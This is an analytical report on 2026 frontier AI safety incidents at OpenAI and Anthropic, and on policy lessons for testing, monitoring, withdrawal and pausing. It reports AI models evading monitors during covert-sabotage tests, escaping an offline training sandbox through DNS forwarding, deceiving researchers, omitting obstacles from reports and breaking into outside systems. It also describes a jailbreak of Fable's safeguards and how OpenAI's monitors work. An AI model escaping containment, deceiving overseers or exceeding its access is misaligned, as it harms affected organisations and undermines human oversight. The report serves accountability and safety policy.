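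On the same day, OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm for release. OpenAI therefore at no point called Astra "Critical" without also calling its safeguards sufficient. But for the previous 25 days Astra might have been "Critical", and some work on it had continued. OpenAI's 2025 policy required it to halt development of a "Critical" model until it had specified a safeguard standard. Whether that duty applied during those 25 days depends on whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the threshold. A policy should settle this in advance, because a company may know least about how to contain a model while it is still unsure whether the model is "Critical".

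OpenAI also announced that its safeguards were sufficient before a new round of red-teaming had finished. Earlier rounds may have given it enough evidence, but a company that has made such an announcement is less free to act on a bad result.

In the release on 3 September, most customers got a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI opened the advanced functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that the company acknowledged these limits would also prevent some legitimate work on fixing security flaws. OpenAI also warned customers that its monitors might interrupt harmless tasks, including long ones unrelated to security.

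Those internal monitors were a second layer of defence, in case Astra acted without authorisation. OpenAI admitted in its summary of the safety evidence that Astra sometimes evaded them when testers told it to sabotage a task without getting caught. OpenAI released it anyway, reasoning that these results came mostly from tests in which the model had instructions to hide, and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security rules at all. The argument is reasonable, but it means the second layer depends partly on the first. If Astra's good behaviour in tests was misleading, the monitors would be less likely to catch what the tests had missed.

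### A second pause and a cancelled release

The next incident came on 20 September. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that an OpenAI research model was asked to identify a blog post's author from clues. When its search tool found nothing useful, it tried to reach search engines directly and failed. It then found that the service for looking up internet addresses forwarded queries to the internet, and used it to question a public chatbot.

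OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and decided never to resume training the one that had got onto the internet. Asking a chatbot for help hurt nobody, so this response was much stronger than the harm required. But the run was supposed to have no internet access, and the model got round that restriction to do a harmless task.

In the same month, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Live Science the model had fallen short on keeping to the limits of its task, getting permission for certain actions and telling users what it had done. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. These failings are more dangerous because the new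 version was supposed to be much better at working without human help, so fewer people would be watching it.

This decision was easier to defend than the release of GPT-6 Astra because it required less evidence. OpenAI only had to show that GPT-6.1 fell short of what the company wanted, not that it would hurt anyone.

### What OpenAI needed before it resumed

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and explained why on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It had set AI agents to break out of its research systems, and they had escaped and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws and configuration mistakes. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company's finding that "almost every one" of the services still offering a limited connection was vulnerable. OpenAI fixed the problems, tightened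 its network and moved training into an offline environment of stored web pages.

More reassuringly, OpenAI also reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This doesn't rule out routes that take some effort to exploit, and capable agents can put in a great deal of effort. The result also depends on the monitors, which Astra had sometimes evaded.

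NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. They announced this on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed. Diario TI notes that outside evaluators had not verified all the fixes. An outside check of the fixes would have been more useful before training resumed, when a bad result could still have delayed it.

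### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. It rated the model "Critical" in cybersecurity and "High" in biology. Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released at its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which concerns how much a model could speed up AI research.

Outside testing led to a change in GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, describes its tests in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). On 26 October, it received several versions of the model, including one with the separate biology classifiers switched off. That version should still have refused requests for help in evading the screening meant to keep dangerous biological material from the wrong people, but it rarely did. GPT-6 Astra had refused such requests in the same set-up. SecureBio told OpenAI about the problem on 30 October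 and by 6 November had an updated version that refused every such request.

Versions with all their safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so testing the finished product would not have revealed the problem. Customers would have received a model with one working layer of protection instead of two, and nobody would have known until someone got past the classifiers.

Other problems remained at release. According to the system card, as quoted by thezvi, OpenAI found the new models easier to jailbreak than before and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Thezvi considers the problem only partly fixed.

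GPT-6.2 was also more likely than GPT-6 to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 partly over a similar problem. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company was dissatisfied with how GPT-6.1 "communicates back to the user" about its work. GPT-6.2 may well have been much better than GPT-6.1 on this and still slightly worse than GPT-6. But OpenAI had not announced a pass mark, so outsiders can't tell whether the model improved enough or the company became more willing to accept the problem. Bloomberg also notes that the release came while OpenAI was raising money and days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading.

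### The recall of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic made its own partial release on 9 June 2026, with two products built on the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on these safeguards.

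Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* sets out the evidence behind the launch. The US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic thought it likely that someone eventually would find one. It claimed that jailbreaks would be either narrow or very expensive to produce, and that monitoring would catch successful attacks quickly. To make this monitoring possible, it began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days, which it admits was unpopular with them.

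On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check people's nationality while they were using the models, so it switched both models off for everyone.

#### What the government was worried about

The order cited national security and, according to Anthropic, gave no details. Anthropic later learned that officials had seen a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got past Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

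The government had reasons to act quickly. It had evidence of a bypass of the model's safeguards, and Anthropic itself had said that without them the model was better at hacking than almost any human expert. Nobody could be sure within a few hours how much more the same method would unlock. If the method had turned out to be universal, each day of delay would have given attackers more time to use it.

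But export controls were a poor fit for the problem. A jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, so an order based on nationality would have left American criminals able to exploit the weakness. In practice everyone lost access to the model, including people who were using it to defend their systems, but only because Anthropic couldn't comply with the order more selectively.

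Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. The company accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a legal process with clear rules and technical evidence. It said it had received only verbal evidence of the bypass.

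#### Whether the bypass mattered

During the suspension, Anthropic tested whether weaker models could do what Fable had done. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit.

The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little they could not already get. It is weaker evidence about what else the bypass could expose, because a weak model and a strong one would give the same answers if the flaws Amazon chose were easy to find. To find out, testers would need to try the bypass on flaws that only a model as strong as Mythos can find, and see whether Fable still refused. Anthropic states that the bypass exposed no abilities unique to Mythos,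 but the comparison doesn't establish that by itself.

Anthropic says the bypass only got into what it calls a safety margin. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it made this margin wider for Fable than for any earlier model. Besides universal jailbreaks, Anthropic distinguishes minor ones, which get the model to answer something inside the margin, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a particular dangerous behaviour. It classes every Fable jailbreak reported by the end of June as minor.

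A margin is a sensible precaution, but the developer should write down before release which requests fall inside it. Otherwise, the developer can always say that whatever an attacker obtained was something it had blocked only to be careful.

#### How the model came back

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only that technique.

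The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. Users had already complained that the first version was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers in Fable's place. Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could find the flaws in Amazon's report, so if its own safeguards allow the request, the user may get much the same answer. This makes sense if Anthropic is right that the answer was harmless, but then the new classifier added little protection against the technique that caused the recall. The classifier would help more if the technique could also have drawn out information that only Fable could provide.

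In a letter on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the talks and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on how to assess the security of AI models. The government let some American organisations use Mythos again that day. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July. Anthropic reports that government researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the new safeguards and those in place when the government issued the order, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

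The Stack's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* described lingering uncertainty about how to assess the next jailbreak. Anthropic and the government had acted without an agreed way to tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one. Anthropic had claimed only that jailbreaks would be narrow or expensive, so a narrow one was consistent with its claim. The government appears to have treated a single jailbreak as enough reason to block the model.

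### A severity scale for jailbreaks

After the recall, Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak on four criteria. The last column of the table is a rough attempt to apply these criteria to Amazon's technique, based on Anthropic's description of it.

| Criterion | Low score | High score | Amazon's technique |
|---|---|---|---|
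| Capability gain | Weaker models or other common tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts | Low, if Anthropic's tests are representative |
| Breadth | It works for one narrow purpose | It works for many kinds of attack | Probably low |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try | Possibly high, since it amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws |
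| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online | Low at first, then higher once Anthropic had described it in public |

The first two criteria describe what an attacker gains, and the other two describe how soon the jailbreak could become a problem in practice. Anthropic's proposal didn't include a formula for combining them, and an obvious one would give bad results.

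Suppose each criterion runs from 1 to 4. A universal jailbreak that one expert found after weeks of work and kept private might score 4, 4, 1 and 1. A well-known trick that gets the model to explain a textbook attack might score 1, 1, 4 and 4. Adding the scores gives 10 for both, and multiplying them gives 16, but the private jailbreak is far more dangerous. If the expert posts it online, its last two scores could rise to 4 overnight, while the textbook trick will remain nearly harmless. A developer would do better to use the first two scores to decide whether a jailbreak needs fixing, and the last two to decide how quickly to fix it.

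Scores also go out of date. Capability gain falls whenever a competitor releases a stronger model with weak safeguards, even though attackers could do just as much with the jailbreak as before. Google DeepMind's comparisons with rival models have the same weakness.

The scale still lacks a rule for when a government or a developer should withdraw a model, the point in dispute in June. Anthropic promises to start work on protections immediately after it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class. But its example of that class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. Work that starts only then would come too late to prevent the first disaster, so a useful scale would also require developers to act on a jailbreak that could be used this way. OpenAI says it is also working with industry partners on a common rating system.

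### When to test again

A developer needs a list of changes that would make it repeat its tests, and the events of 2026 suggest several.

| What changes | What may no longer be true | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model | It refuses what the last version refused | An early GPT-6.2 Astra had lost refusals that GPT-6 Astra had |
| A safeguard | It stops old attacks and allows legitimate work | Fable's new classifier blocked more harmless coding requests |
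| The product around the model | The model behaves as it did in the tests | OpenAI began using Astra to run always-on agents |
| Who has access | Everyone with access has passed the checks | OpenAI planned to extend Astra's strongest cyber functions beyond the first testers |
| What attackers know | Nobody has a cheap way past the safeguards | Amazon's researchers found a bypass of Fable within days of its launch |
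| The test itself | The published results are correct | OpenAI corrected some of Astra's scores after finding a mistake in the set-up |

Two of these examples come from the change log of Astra's system card (OpenAI, 2026). The mistake affected a health test rather than a safety test, and OpenAI found it 19 days after release. The always-on agents, called "dots", appeared in the log a week later. OpenAI describes them as built on existing abilities, but an agent that runs continuously has more chances to do something rare and harmful than a chatbot that waits for questions. Tests of the chatbot wouldn't show how often the agent does so.

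Developers also need to retest on fixed dates, since attackers don't always publish what they learn. Each test should include the jailbreaks that worked before, to check that a later change hasn't reopened an old weakness. It should also include ordinary requests, to check that repairs haven't made the product useless.

### Watching the model in use

Monitoring has to catch whatever the tests miss. OpenAI's monitoring system for training and internal use starts with detectors that need little computing power and read the model's internal activity as it produces each token. Anything suspicious goes to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its reasoning and the sequence of events. The company estimates that this takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

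Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI monitored mainly the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools by models at least as capable as Sol, and for every use of Astra with tools. A monitor can still miss misconduct, so developers should plant realistic examples and count how many it catches.

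Some failures are found only when someone reviews old records. According to UA.News, on 18 June an OpenAI agent researching Australian health spending got into a government statistics service and then three more government systems. The Australian authorities criticised OpenAI for not telling them until almost three months later. After a wider review of its models' activity, OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised actions by its agents. A developer should therefore set a deadline for warning the people affected as well as for fixing the fault, because those people may need to check for damage themselves.

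### How fast a repair has to be

An attack lasts as long as it takes to notice it, decide how to respond, and carry out the response. A promise about only one of these steps can be misleading. For example, the one-month repair promise in the plan by Clymer and colleagues helps only if the developer finds the weakness soon enough.

OpenAI set time limits on the first two stages for its internal systems. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff should then pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under these rules, a dangerous run should last at most about an hour after the monitors first detect a problem.

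In the incident on 20 September, the monitors detected the agent's behaviour in less than 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it soon afterwards. But the automatic stop that should have ended the run didn't work, and it took about two and a half hours for someone to stop it by hand. An agent that sends one request a second could send 9,000 in that time, so the quick detection was of limited use.

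Repairs to released models can take longer. Fable's users got it back 19 days after the order, which included time for negotiations with the government as well as work on the classifier. Nobody could exploit the bypass during those 19 days because the model was switched off. A developer that leaves its model running during repairs needs to make them much faster, or to block the dangerous functions until they are finished. Anthropic and OpenAI now both have teams that respond to reported jailbreaks at any hour.

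### Practising a withdrawal

Developers often offer to withdraw a model if its safeguards fail, and some safety arguments depend on their ability to do so. The Fable recall is evidence that a company can withdraw a model on the day it decides to, even when hundreds of millions of people use it. The recall also exposed a gap in Anthropic's preparation, because the company could switch the model off for everyone but not for a particular group alone.

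A developer should therefore practise several kinds of withdrawal before it needs one:

1. Switch off one dangerous function and leave the rest of the model running.
2. Cut off one customer, or everyone in one group, and check that they can't get back in through another account.
3. Replace the model with a weaker one, as Anthropic does for blocked requests, and check that the weaker model is safe for the same uses.
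4. Switch the model off everywhere, including on the systems of cloud companies that resell it.
5. Trigger the automatic stop with a harmless imitation of an attack, and time how long everything takes.

The last exercise could have revealed the fault that delayed OpenAI in September. Staff also need to know who can order a withdrawal at night or without the chief executive. They should warn customers who rely on the model for security or medical work that it could be withdrawn, because these customers may need a replacement ready. Otherwise the company may hesitate in an emergency because switching the model off would itself be dangerous.

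### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

Anthropic once promised to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It removed that promise when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The company's reason, which Axios quotes from the new policy, was that the world could become less safe if one developer paused to add protections while others carried on without strong ones.

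This argument has some merit. The developers who kept going might be the least careful ones, and a careful company that had fallen behind would have less influence over how others build and regulate AI. Leaving a promise in writing that the company no longer meant to honour would also be misleading. Axios describes a June post by Anthropic as calling for a global pause in AI development, which fits the same reasoning because no company would fall behind if all of them stopped.

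One objection is that every developer can use this argument. If each refuses to pause because the others might not, none will pause, even if all would prefer that everyone did. One way to avoid this is to promise in advance to pause, which gives competitors some reason to believe they won't be pausing alone.

The argument also applies better to some dangers than to others. A competitor's progress may be a reason to release a model whose safeguards are slightly weaker than the company would like, but it is a much worse reason to keep training a model that the company can't contain. If that model broke into a hospital's computers, another company's carelessness would not reduce the harm to the hospital.

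The new policy also replaced a promise that outsiders could check. They could ask whether Anthropic had lost the ability to control a model and, if so, whether it had stopped. The company can now weigh the same facts against its competitors' behaviour and decide to continue.

OpenAI's pauses are some evidence that a company can afford to stop. OpenAI halted important training for two weeks in the summer and for 11 days in September, and cancelled a release, yet it was still raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. But the pauses were short, and engineers knew how to work on the problems. Anthropic's old promise could have required it to stop for as long as it took to solve a problem that nobody understood, and OpenAI's pauses are little evidence of how much that would cost.

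In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than three weeks earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems. The break-ins happened in a misconfigured test environment, so the guardrails on Anthropic's products may have had little to do with them. Even so, they were a reason to want a promise that covered training and testing as well as products.

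A developer that finds an open-ended promise too risky could make a narrower one, to stop any training run in which a model escapes its containment and to restart only after outsiders have confirmed that the escape route is closed. OpenAI stopped such a run in September without having promised to. The condition on restarting would have kept its training paused until the outside evaluators had finished checking the repairs.
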